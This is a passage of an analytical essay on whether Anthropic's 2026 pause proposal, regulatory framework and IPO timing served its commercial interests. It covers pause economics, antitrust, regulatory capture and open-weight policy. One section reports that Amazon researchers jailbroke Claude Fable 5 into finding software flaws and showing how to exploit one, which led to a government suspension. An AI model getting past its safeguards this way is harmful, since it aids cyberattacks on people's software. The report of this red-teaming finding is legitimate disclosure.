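The two premises are therefore more compatible than they first seem. Anthropic could have been both ahead with business customers and short of chips because demand had grown faster than it planned. A pause would let it move chips from training to paying customers and add new capacity while no rival released anything better. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), the company had committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure by November, with $70 billion of it due within twelve months.

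But Anthropic's rivals could also keep building data centres during a pause unless the terms forbade it, and nobody has drafted any terms. When training resumed, the lab with the most compute would be best placed to build the next leading model. That could easily be Google, which designs its own chips and pays for them out of a large existing business.

### Anthropic's position in June and since

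On public evidence, Anthropic's models were narrowly ahead in June. Artificial Analysis (2026), which combines the results of many tests into an Intelligence Index, ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first on 28 May with 61.4 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the previous leader, was 1.2 points behind. Anthropic had held first place for a week when the June post appeared.

On 9 June, five days after the post, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model it offered to the public. Artificial Analysis put it nearly five points ahead of any other lab's best model. A ban on training that began on 4 June would not necessarily have stopped Anthropic from selling a model it had already trained. Unless OpenAI or Google also had a strong model in reserve, a freeze might therefore have protected a bigger lead than the rankings showed on 4 June, which would strengthen the critics' case.

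The lead shrank within weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported on 17 July that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 on the firm's index, one point behind Fable 5. Six labs, two of them Chinese, had a model above 50, up from two labs in early June. (The firm revised its index between May and July, so scores from those two months are not comparable.) Sol also cost less per task than Fable 5, at $1.04 against $2.75, and scored higher on the firm's separate index of coding agents, at 80 against 77. A market leader that wanted a pause for commercial reasons would have wanted to prevent rivals from catching up in this way.

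Anthropic still held first place. Its Claude Opus 5 led the index in August, according to Artificial Analysis, and OpenAI's new models reached only second place in November.

The financial comparison also favours Anthropic, though by less than some of the figures suggest.

| Measure | Around June 2026 | October to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Run rate of $47 billion in May, against over $40 billion for OpenAI in August | $17 billion in the third quarter, against $10 billion |
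| Valuation | $965 billion, against $852 billion | $1.5 trillion at listing, against $1.25 trillion in OpenAI's last private round |
| Models | First on the Intelligence Index, by 1.2 points | First on the Intelligence Index, level with OpenAI on Epoch AI's index |

In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had crossed $47 billion in May and that OpenAI's was now over $40 billion, but warned that the companies may calculate theirs differently. The June valuations are also hard to compare because investors set them at different times. Mawson (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic races ahead of OpenAI to listing line* that OpenAI's came from a round earlier in the year, while Anthropic's had climbed from $380 billion to $965 billion in the three months after February. The later date of Anthropic's valuation could account for much of the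 gap.

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in its IPO on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). A week later, *AI* (Parekh, 2026) put the value of its traded shares at about $1.2 trillion, slightly below OpenAI's. The share price had barely moved, so the two figures must cover different sets of shares.

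Commentators now disagree about which company is closest behind Anthropic. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, named Google. He noted that OpenAI's operating loss in the last quarter was 24 times Anthropic's, and that Anthropic takes 55 per cent of what businesses spend on direct access to language models. The 55 per cent figure comes from Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor. Parekh also described a two-horse race, but between Anthropic and OpenAI. He expected OpenAI's run rate to reach about $70 billion and Anthropic's $81 billion. The experts in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026) thought that OpenAI's consumer business and accelerating revenue might make a better financial story than Anthropic's.

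Bianchi was right that Anthropic was a market leader, and it still is. But first place in models changed hands in May and nearly did again in July, so without a pause Anthropic could not count on keeping it.

### What a twelve-month freeze would be worth

A company's revenue is its share of the market multiplied by the size of the market. A freeze protects the leader's share. It probably also slows the growth of the market, because some customers will only start buying, or buy more, when models can do more. The leader comes out ahead only if

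share with a freeze × market with a freeze > share without one × market without one.

An example with round numbers shows how this works. The assumptions are:

- The leader has 40 per cent of a market worth $125 billion a year, which gives it a run rate of $50 billion, close to Anthropic's in May.
- Without a pause, the market grows by 25 per cent a quarter.
- With a pause, it grows by 10 per cent a quarter as more customers take up the models that already exist.
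- If open-weight developers carry on, they match the frozen models after three months. From then on, the leader's revenue falls by 10 per cent a quarter.

The three-month gap comes from Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which used Artificial Analysis scores to estimate that in December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed-weight models. The other numbers are only illustrative. Each yearly total below is the sum of four quarters, each calculated at the leader's run rate at the end of that quarter.

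| Case | Leader's run rate after 12 months | Leader's revenue over the year |
|---|---|---|
| No pause, leader keeps its 40% | $122 billion | $90 billion |
| No pause, leader's share falls steadily to 20% | $61 billion | $59 billion |
| Pause that binds every lab | $73 billion | $64 billion |
| Pause that misses open-weight developers | $40 billion | $47 billion |

A leader that can hold its share loses by pausing, since it ends the year at $73 billion instead of $122 billion. A pause that binds everyone benefits the leader only if its share would otherwise have fallen from 40 per cent to below about 24 per cent within a year, the break-even point given by 40 × (1.10 ÷ 1.25)⁴. A leader about to lose half its share would therefore gain from the pause.

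The result depends largely on how fast the market would have grown. At 15 per cent a quarter, the leader would gain from a freeze if it expected its share to fall below about 33 per cent, which could happen to any company after one bad product launch. At 48 per cent a quarter, the threshold drops to about 12 per cent. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 48 per cent between the second and third quarters, from $11.5 billion to $17 billion. This was a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, because revenue had more than doubled in the quarter before. A company growing this fast in June had more to lose from a freeze than almost any other business.

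A critic's best reply is that a pause might barely slow the market. Most businesses may still be learning to use the models they have, in which case adoption alone could keep sales growing for a year. If the market grew by 25 per cent a quarter with or without a pause, the leader would give up nothing by pausing, and would benefit even if it expected to lose only a little market share without a pause. The whole economic case against the company depends on how much of its growth came from new models and how much from customers catching up with old ones, which nobody outside Anthropic can say.

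#### Profit now and growth later

Revenue also leaves out the cost of training, which a pause would save. PitchBook (2026), a private-company data firm, estimated that Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of providing the service, was about 44 per cent in the second quarter. In the example, a pause reduces revenue over the year by $26 billion for a leader that would have kept its share. At a 44 per cent margin, that is $11.6 billion of gross profit. A leader that saved more than this on training would make more money in the paused year than it would have without the pause, though it would end the year smaller.

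That is possible for a company that spent $5 billion on short-term compute in one quarter, although some of that capacity surely served customers. Long contracts are harder to escape. Anthropic owed $70 billion over the twelve months from November, more than the $64 billion that the leader in the example earns during its year of pause. The comparison is rough, because the example starts in June and isn't based on actual accounts, but it shows why a company that had ordered compute for rapid growth might be afraid to stop growing.

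Investors had also paid for growth. PitchBook calculated that the $965 billion valuation required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Reaching the lower figure in three years would take annual growth of 41 per cent from a run rate of $122 billion, or 68 per cent from $73 billion. Shareholders might accept a pause if they thought it would make Anthropic's dominance permanent, but the labs would start competing again when it ended.

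#### Open-weight developers

A pause that misses open-weight developers is worse for the leader than no pause, even if its share would have halved without one. After three months, customers can download a model as good as the one they are paying for, and after that a better one. Even if the gap were six months, Raschka's estimate for the best American open-weight model, the leader would end the year at $49 billion, slightly below where it started.

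The assumed fall in revenue may be too steep. Businesses also pay for security and support, and moving to another model takes work. A pause might also slow open-weight developers if part of their progress comes from training on the output of the leading closed models, because they would have no new ones to learn from. Still, a company that wanted a freeze for the money would need it to cover open-weight models, which is one reason Garicano expected a ban on them to follow.

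#### What happened without a pause

The labs did not pause in June, so the example can be compared with what followed. Anthropic's run rate rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Revenue Run Rate Hits $65 Billion* (2026), and to $81 billion by late November, which is growth of about 31 per cent a quarter. Had a pause in June cut that to 10 per cent a quarter, the run rate would have reached about $57 billion by then. Without a pause, Anthropic also stayed ahead of OpenAI, despite July's launches.

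Competing therefore seems to have served Anthropic better than a freeze would have. The company could not have known this in June and might have feared a much worse summer. But its revenue was growing even faster in June than it did later, so a company seeking only profit would have had strong reasons to keep going. This weakens the charge that Anthropic wanted its rivals to stop to help its own sales, though a short pause, or one that began after growth had slowed, could still benefit a leader.

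### Why rivals would agree

Anthropic's proposal needs the consent of the companies that a pause would supposedly hurt. If a pause helped only Anthropic, the others would refuse, and Anthropic would have no pause to profit from.

Yet at least one rival had reportedly made a similar offer. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford who has advised Meta, wrote that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said he would support a global pause if every frontier developer complied. This account is second-hand, from a post by Hall that Business Insider quoted. If it is accurate, the leading company was not the only one willing to pause if everyone else did, because Google's models trailed both Anthropic's and OpenAI's in June.

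Google might have its own commercial reasons to want a pause. During a pause, labs could no longer compete by building better models, so they would compete on price and reach. Google would be well placed for this. Pejic pointed to its chips, its cloud business, and products that people already use, from search to smartphones. He also wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had been "just a single bear market away from falling behind", because both depended on new money from investors. A pause that made investors nervous could hurt Anthropic more than Google, even if Anthropic led in models.

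Game theory offers two models of the choice each lab faces. In a prisoner's dilemma, every lab does better by racing whatever the others do, so promises to stop are worthless unless somebody enforces them. In an assurance game, every lab prefers to stop as long as the others do, and races only because it doesn't trust them to stop. Anthropic's pledge and Hassabis's reported view both describe an assurance game. If they are sincere, inspections that proved everyone had stopped might be enough. If either company would secretly prefer to race while the other waits, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, and inspections would have to come with penalties. Public statements cannot show which game the labs are in, because a lab that meant to cheat would also say it was willing to stop.

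OpenAI, by contrast, held that governments must set the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported alongside the June post. That position rules out a pause that the companies run themselves but would allow one that a government orders.

Others thought governments would be the obstacle. Enderle told SiliconANGLE that the economic and security stakes were too high for any superpower to "willingly hit the brakes now". Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, took the warning seriously in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, but called a pause "structurally unlikely".

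Hall was more hopeful, though he doubted that a pause could cover Chinese companies or open-source models. He suggested that labs might agree to slow the release of models to consumers while they continued to develop them. Such a deal would be easier to check because releases are public. It would also suit an incumbent, because established products would face no new competition while research continued. But it would do little about the danger Anthropic described, which comes from AI systems that build their successors inside the lab. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to protect its sales, it would have done better to ask for a slowdown in releases.

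### The antitrust suit and the waiver

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company). They alleged that the four companies' leaders had publicly supported slowing AI development, and that this amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

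Bianchi argues that a freeze would help Anthropic and hurt its rivals, while the subscribers argue that it would help all the companies and hurt their customers. The subscribers' argument makes more economic sense in one respect, because every lab that stops training saves the cost of it, so a joint pause could raise profits for leaders and followers alike. Customers would then pay for models that had stopped improving, and the labs would resemble a cartel that holds back quality instead of limiting output to raise prices.

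US antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but it lets them hold the same opinion. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that a complaint must contain facts that suggest an actual agreement, and that similar behaviour alone is not enough. Anthropic's pledge gives the subscribers some support, since "we expect to stop if you do" sounds rather like an offer. The companies' behaviour gives them much less, because companies that had secretly agreed to slow down would be unlikely to release models so quickly. OpenAI and SpaceXAI both released new frontier models within the same eight days in July, and Artificial Analysis wrote in November that Google was continuing to speed up its releases.

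A real agreement to pause would carry more legal risk than the public statements. The parties would want to argue that unrestrained competition was unsafe, but the Supreme Court rejected that type of argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, claiming that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that competitors may not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

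Dario Amodei therefore had a legitimate reason to ask the US government for an antitrust waiver, and the Associated Press reported that he had asked for a narrow one covering safety talks. A suspicious reader may see a market leader seeking permission to coordinate with its rivals, though companies that already had a secret agreement would have little reason to draw the government's attention to it. How far the request supports either reading depends on what a waiver would cover. Permission to compare verification methods would give Anthropic almost no commercial advantage, while permission to agree on when to release models could be worth billions.

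Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that labs don't need to wait for a waiver to work on safety. They can do a lot without one, such as publishing their test results. But his answer does not settle whether they could lawfully agree with each other to stop training, which is much closer to what the law forbids.

Antitrust specialists took a position between the two. The US Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, put the question to several of them for *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance, the labs could learn in advance which conversations are safe to have, and courts could still punish a deal that went further. That might be enough for Anthropic to start work on verification, but probably not to carry out a pause.

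A government could remove most of the legal risk by ordering the pause itself. Companies that stop because the law requires it have made no agreement with one another, and US courts generally protect the right to lobby for such a law, even when the lobbyist hopes it will hurt a competitor.

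## The charge that Anthropic wanted regulation written in its favour

A law can keep competitors out of a market for decades, whereas a pause would eventually end. Testing the accusation that Anthropic wanted such a law requires looking at the rules it asked for and who would pay for them.

### The theory of regulatory capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of this idea, the economist George Stigler argued that companies often want regulation because the state can do things for them that they cannot do themselves. It can subsidise them, fix their prices, keep out new competitors or hold back substitutes. He wrote, for example, that butter makers want the state to suppress margarine. His argument challenged the common assumption that governments regulate an industry to protect the public and that companies resist. Companies tend to get the rules they want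 because each has a lot at stake, while the cost to any one customer is too small to be worth campaigning against.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle described how moral campaigners and businesses that stand to profit can support the same regulation. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the same laws because they shut down legal competitors for a day. The two groups didn't have to meet for the Baptists to give politicians a respectable reason to pass laws that benefited the bootleggers. The investor Marc Andreessen applied the phrase to AI in 2023, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and some AI chief executives as the bootleggers. If the theory fits Anthropic, the company plays both roles.

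Bootleggers' support for a law doesn't show whether Sunday drinking does any harm, but it is a reason to read the law closely, because commercial supporters can shape the details in their own favour. In the late 1970s, the US government required new coal power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler explained in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) that environmentalists were allied with producers of high-sulphur coal, who would have lost customers if power stations could comply by switching to cleaner coal. Anthropic's proposals might contain a similar provision that does more for Anthropic than for safety.

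The most common way a safety law helps large companies is through compliance costs. Suppose a law makes every AI developer, whatever its size, spend $20 million a year on tests, outside evaluators and reports. Two developers each earn a 15 per cent profit on their sales.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $50 billion | $100 million |
| Profit before the law | $7.5 billion | $15 million |
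| Cost of the law as a share of revenue | 0.04% | 20% |
| Profit after the law | $7.48 billion | Loss of $5 million |

The law barely affects the large developer but may force the small one to close. The large developer can even profit from this. If it keeps 44 cents of each extra dollar in sales, PitchBook's estimate of Anthropic's gross margin, it recovers its $20 million after winning about $45 million of the small developer's business.

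An exemption for developers with less than $500 million in revenue reverses this. The small developer survives because it pays nothing, so the large one pays $20 million without gaining any customers. The burden falls hardest on a company just above the threshold. With $510 million in revenue and the same margin, it would lose about a quarter of its profit.

### Sacks's accusation and the replies

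David Sacks made the best-known version of the charge on 14 October 2025, while he was still the White House's AI adviser. Responding to a post by Jack Clark, he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

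Dario Amodei gave a fuller answer a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety protocols. Amodei pointed out that the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, so it made no sense for the company to harm them.

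The exemption is a good answer to Sacks. The point about customers is weaker, because Anthropic has a commercial reason to treat startups that build products on Claude well, but not those that train competing models. Anthropic had also considered a lower threshold earlier in 2025. In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, it gave about $100 million in revenue as an example of where duties might begin, and asked startups for their views. California's law was therefore gentler on medium-sized companies than Anthropic's example.

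Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate also opposed the ban, voting 99 to 1 to remove it. Amodei said he would prefer one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

In June 2026, critics began to focus on particular rules rather than on startups in general. Business Insider reported that Kylan Gibbs expected officials to turn first to whoever had warned them, and that he placed Anthropic in a tradition of large companies that promote rules "only they can pay their way through". Luis Garicano predicted that frightened officials would ban open-weight models, a version of Stigler's argument that butter producers want margarine suppressed.

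The Internet Governance Project (IGP), a research group, feared that national security agencies would take control of AI, encouraged by Anthropic's talk of danger. It did not accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture. Two days before the June post, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of the most capable models for up to 30 days before their wider release. IGP compared this with the decades in which the US government classed encryption as a weapon and tried to keep strong versions away from civilians. It also wondered whether Anthropic's promise to consult outsiders was sincere, and said it looked forward to an invitation.

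### What Amodei asked for on 10 June

Six days after Anthropic's June post, which did not propose a law, the company's chief executive proposed one in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei compared AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, and based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Companies would have to submit their most powerful models to outside testing, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed. He said Anthropic would give its proposals "substantial financial backing".

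Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said the ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance.

The details are in the Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) released with the essay. A developer would have to meet both of these conditions before the rules applied to it:

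- It develops models that take more than 10²⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The first condition is not very demanding. A chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 7 million hours to reach 10²⁵, which would cost about $14 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Plenty of companies could afford that, so in practice who has to comply depends on the money thresholds.

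Companies that do would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, pay for an outside evaluator to review it, and report serious incidents within 15 days. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue, unlike the $20 million cost in the example.

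The exemption for smaller companies is the opposite of a scrubber rule, since it helps competitors but sacrifices some safety. A lab with $100 million in revenue and a modest research budget could release a model that helps people make biological weapons, and none of these duties would apply to it. Anthropic conceded that a threshold based on what models can do might eventually make more sense. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that when Sacks repeated his accusation in August, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. The text supports his claim for most small companies.

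It does less for the companies that could replace Anthropic. A new lab that spends $1 billion a year on research would have to comply before it had sold anything. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and lets METR review them. Much of the framework would require competitors to do what Anthropic does now, which would cost them more than it costs Anthropic. This is the strongest evidence for the charge in the text of the proposal, but a company that believes in its own safety practices and wants others to adopt them would be expected to propose the same thing.

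#### The power to block a model

The framework is milder than the comparison with the FAA suggests. The FAA certifies an airliner before it carries passengers, whereas under the options Anthropic offered lawmakers, an agency would mostly act after a developer had broken a rule or an assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then fine the developer, forbid it to release more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

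Anthropic also listed ways to limit this power. Lawmakers could require the agency to go to court for each penalty, bar it from acting on its own judgement of the risk, or begin with a "lighter-touch model" and revisit it later. Someone who cared only about safety might have asked for a more powerful agency, but a company that wanted to use the agency against its competitors probably would have too, since these limits would also protect the competitors.

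#### Anthropic's change of position

Anthropic had not always wanted the government to have such power. In 2024, when California was considering a stricter bill, SB 1047, Anthropic asked legislators to narrow the state's authority to act before any harm had occurred. Amodei explained the change in the June essay by saying that the dangers were still too vague in 2024 for anyone to write good rules, and that Claude Mythos had since shown the risks were real.

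A critic would point out that Anthropic's annual run rate had grown from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026. The $20 million law in the example would have cost 2 per cent of the first figure and 0.04 per cent of the second. Anthropic would have changed its mind at about the same time under either explanation, so the change is only weak evidence for one over the other.

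### Open-weight models, copying and chips

Garicano predicted a ban on open-weight models. Anthropic's framework does not include one, or any special rule for releasing a model's weights. It requires developers to protect their weights from theft, but this does not prevent a company from publishing its own weights.

In July, reports suggested that US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 companies signed a letter in support of open weights. Anthropic did not sign, as State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* pointed out, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. In a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei replied that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition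 without stopping criminals or foreign armies. He agreed with much of the letter but disputed its claim that wide access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

Amodei asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Such tests could be much harder for an open-weight model to pass, because under the framework evaluators would judge a model with its safeguards in place. Anthropic can monitor Claude's users, block dangerous requests and withdraw the model altogether. A developer that has published its model's weights can do none of this reliably, as Amodei acknowledged. A closed model could therefore be allowed on the market while an equally capable open one was not.

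Garicano's fear could come true this way without a ban, although only for the most capable open models. A defender would say the difference in treatment reflects a real difference in risk, and Amodei mentioned research that might make open models safer. The July statement also seems to go further than the June framework. It exempts less capable models, including those from startups and universities, while the June framework exempts companies below its financial thresholds. A powerful open-weight model from a company with little revenue might therefore escape the June rules but not the July ones.

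Anthropic's commercial interest is clearest on distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic wants the government to crack down on industrial-scale distillation, and its framework would create channels for large developers to report it to the authorities and to one another. In June, Anthropic complained to the US Senate that the Chinese company Alibaba had carried out "the largest known distillation attack" against it, according to Quartz (2026). Amodei argues on national security grounds that distillation helps an authoritarian government stay within a few months of the American frontier. But distillation also lets competitors offer something like Claude for much less, so a company with no interest in safety would want the same crackdown.

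Gibbs was also right that Anthropic would try to influence chip exports to China, but predicting this required no guess about hidden motives, because Amodei had openly asked for tighter controls long before June. If Chinese labs get fewer chips, Anthropic and every other American lab face weaker competition. Anthropic has also given up some revenue by refusing to sell its services to companies under Chinese control.

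### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published a week before Amodei's essay, insisted that governments should set the rules, but its plan would give them less power than Anthropic's framework would.

| | California's SB 53 | OpenAI's plan | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and models above 10²⁶ operations | Developers of the most capable models, with no figures given | Developers above 10²⁵ operations and one of two money thresholds |
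| Who checks the models | The developer, which publishes its methods | A federal centre, before release, once it has enough staff | The developer and an outside evaluator |
| Can the government block a model? | No | No | Yes, with limits |
| What happens to state laws | Not applicable | Congress overrides those on frontier safety | Congress leaves them alone unless federal law is at least as strong |

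OpenAI wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, to evaluate the most capable models before release. Governments would set the rules, but OpenAI would still decide when to release its models, because CAISI could not stop a release, only recommend changes. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the think tank Institute for Security + Technology, examined the OpenAI plan clause by clause. Khan accepted that narrow rules are easier on small companies, but compared the required audits and evaluations to a "tollbooth" that a startup reaches when it tries to enter the frontier. Whether these requirements protect established companies depends on where the threshold is set and who pays, and OpenAI specified neither. Anthropic specified its thresholds and suggested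 that governments or a pooled fund could help pay for evaluators.

Khan also identified standard-setting as a route to capture, largely separate from exemptions. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control. OpenAI proposed that CAISI develop the methods with the labs. Khan described an agency that keeps updating its standards as "continuously open to influence by the most technically capable party". Anthropic's framework has the same weakness, because any agency enforcing it would need help from people who understand frontier models, and many of them work at Anthropic.

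If Anthropic only wanted rules that were easy on itself, OpenAI's plan would have served it better. Under that plan, Anthropic could have released any model it liked, and a single federal law would have replaced the state ones. But OpenAI's plan doesn't rule out the charge against the industry as a whole. In July, Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, welcomed the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, all of which Anthropic had supported. Stigler wrote mostly about whole industries, and his theory roughly predicts that leading companies will agree on the rules for their own market.

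### The government shuts down Anthropic's models

On 12 June, two days after Amodei asked for a power to block dangerous models, the US government used a power it already had to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both released three days earlier. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

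The government was worried about a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit them. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic but also sells competing models, as Roytburg (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*. Anthropic answered that other models could find the same flaws. It later tested eight models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could reproduce the exploit.

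Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company repeated that governments should be able to block unsafe models, as long as they follow a legal process that is fair, clear and based on technical facts. The letter it had received did not explain the security concern in detail.

The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and help develop standards for future models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also trained a new filter that stopped the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but blocked programmers' harmless requests more often. Bove (2026)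 called the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Gibbs had expected officials to consult Anthropic because they trusted it. They consulted it after a fight instead, but the company still gained influence. Anthropic announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and hoped that this work would become "the basis for systematic rules for the whole industry". It also promised the government early access to its models, dedicated staff and significant computing power. The order hurt Anthropic, but it also showed why large companies cope better with regulators. A small lab could not have offered all that, and might not have survived 18 days without its main product.

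*Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's S-1, made public on 26 October, warned investors that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Companies list many risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning alone would mean little. But Anthropic could already point to events such as the June controls and the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. It also told investors that it had supported political groups and expected to continue.

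### Whether the harm refutes the charge

The June controls show that Anthropic had not captured the people who issued them. They don't rule out that it sought favourable rules, since companies often lobby a government and lose, and Anthropic openly spends money to influence AI policy. Sacks seems to have changed his mind about how well the strategy was working. In October 2025 he called it sophisticated, but by June he was joking that a lab that talked this way must be trying to get itself nationalised, which few shareholders would want.

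The better evidence is that Anthropic knew the administration was hostile to it when it made its proposal. By 10 June, Sacks had attacked the company from the White House, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic. A company that hoped to control its regulator would have been reckless to offer that administration a new power over AI models. This counts against the cruder versions of the charge, in which Anthropic expected officials to do as it asked.

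A critic could reply that laws outlast presidents, and that a later government might be friendlier to Anthropic. Anthropic also had a selfish reason to want a strict law, even under Trump. The safeguards it suggested to lawmakers included equal treatment for equally capable models and a quick way for developers to challenge a penalty in court. Under a law with these safeguards, Anthropic could have contested an order like that of 12 June instead of sending staff to Washington to plead. But wanting protection from arbitrary orders doesn't require wanting to keep anyone out of the market, and Anthropic's competitors would have had the same protection. OpenAI might have welcomed it too, since the government also asked it to limit its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

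## The charge that the call was timed for the stock market listing

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when it published the June post, so future shareholders may have been among the readers it wanted to reach. Gary Marcus and others who made this charge had to show only that Anthropic chose the date or the message to help the sale, not that a pause would happen or that any law would pass.

On 28 May, Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion. On Monday 1 June, Anthropic (2026) said it had confidentially sent a draft S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales in the United States. It had not yet decided how many shares to sell or at what price. It published the June post that Thursday, 4 June.

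Anthropic filed to go public before it published the post, but some accounts reverse the order. Memorandum's newsletter *Anthropic's Billion-Dollar Contradiction* (2026) described a company that warns about AI and "then files to go public". Another newsletter, *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, pointed out that the order is "easy to get backwards". The post cannot have helped prepare for the filing, although it could still have helped the share sale that followed.

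### From the dates to a motive

Most reporters mentioned the filing and the call together and left readers to infer a connection. Bloomberg wrote that Anthropic, days after filing, had suggested slowing the technologies that were "minting cash for the company". InvestmentNews, a trade publication for financial advisers, treated the post as a puzzle rather than a sales pitch. Its article *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO* (2026) said it "might seem odd" for a company approaching a $1 trillion listing to ask whether its industry should stop. Gizmodo did see a motive, but used it to explain why the proposal was so cautious.

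Fudan University gave the fullest version of the argument on 17 June. It argued that a company about to list needs a strong story and that Anthropic's story is safety, which Fudan considered an important source of the company's high valuation. Like Enderle, Fudan saw the post's figures as a way to show investors that Anthropic leads its field. It called stressing safety just before a listing "commercially understandable".

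Anthropic was also racing OpenAI to go public. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, analysts thought that being first could be decisive, because investors might not have the appetite for two huge AI offerings at once. This gave Anthropic a reason to remind investors how it differed from OpenAI.

These arguments show that Anthropic could have benefited from the post, but not that it would have published something else, or at another time, if it had not been going public. Fudan's own history of the company makes it harder to believe that the listing made such a difference. It describes a steady run of similar output, including regular reports on the criminal use of Claude since August 2025, a new institute in March 2026, and a BBC interview in which Jack Clark complained that the AI industry had a gas pedal but no brake. Fudan interpreted this as a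 long campaign to build a brand. But if the campaign began in 2025, the filing isn't needed to explain why Anthropic added to it in June.

### What Anthropic had said before

Anthropic's earlier statements support it on one point and the critics on another.

| Date in 2026 | Statement | Position on slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| January | Dario Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* | Stopping or substantially slowing AI is untenable |
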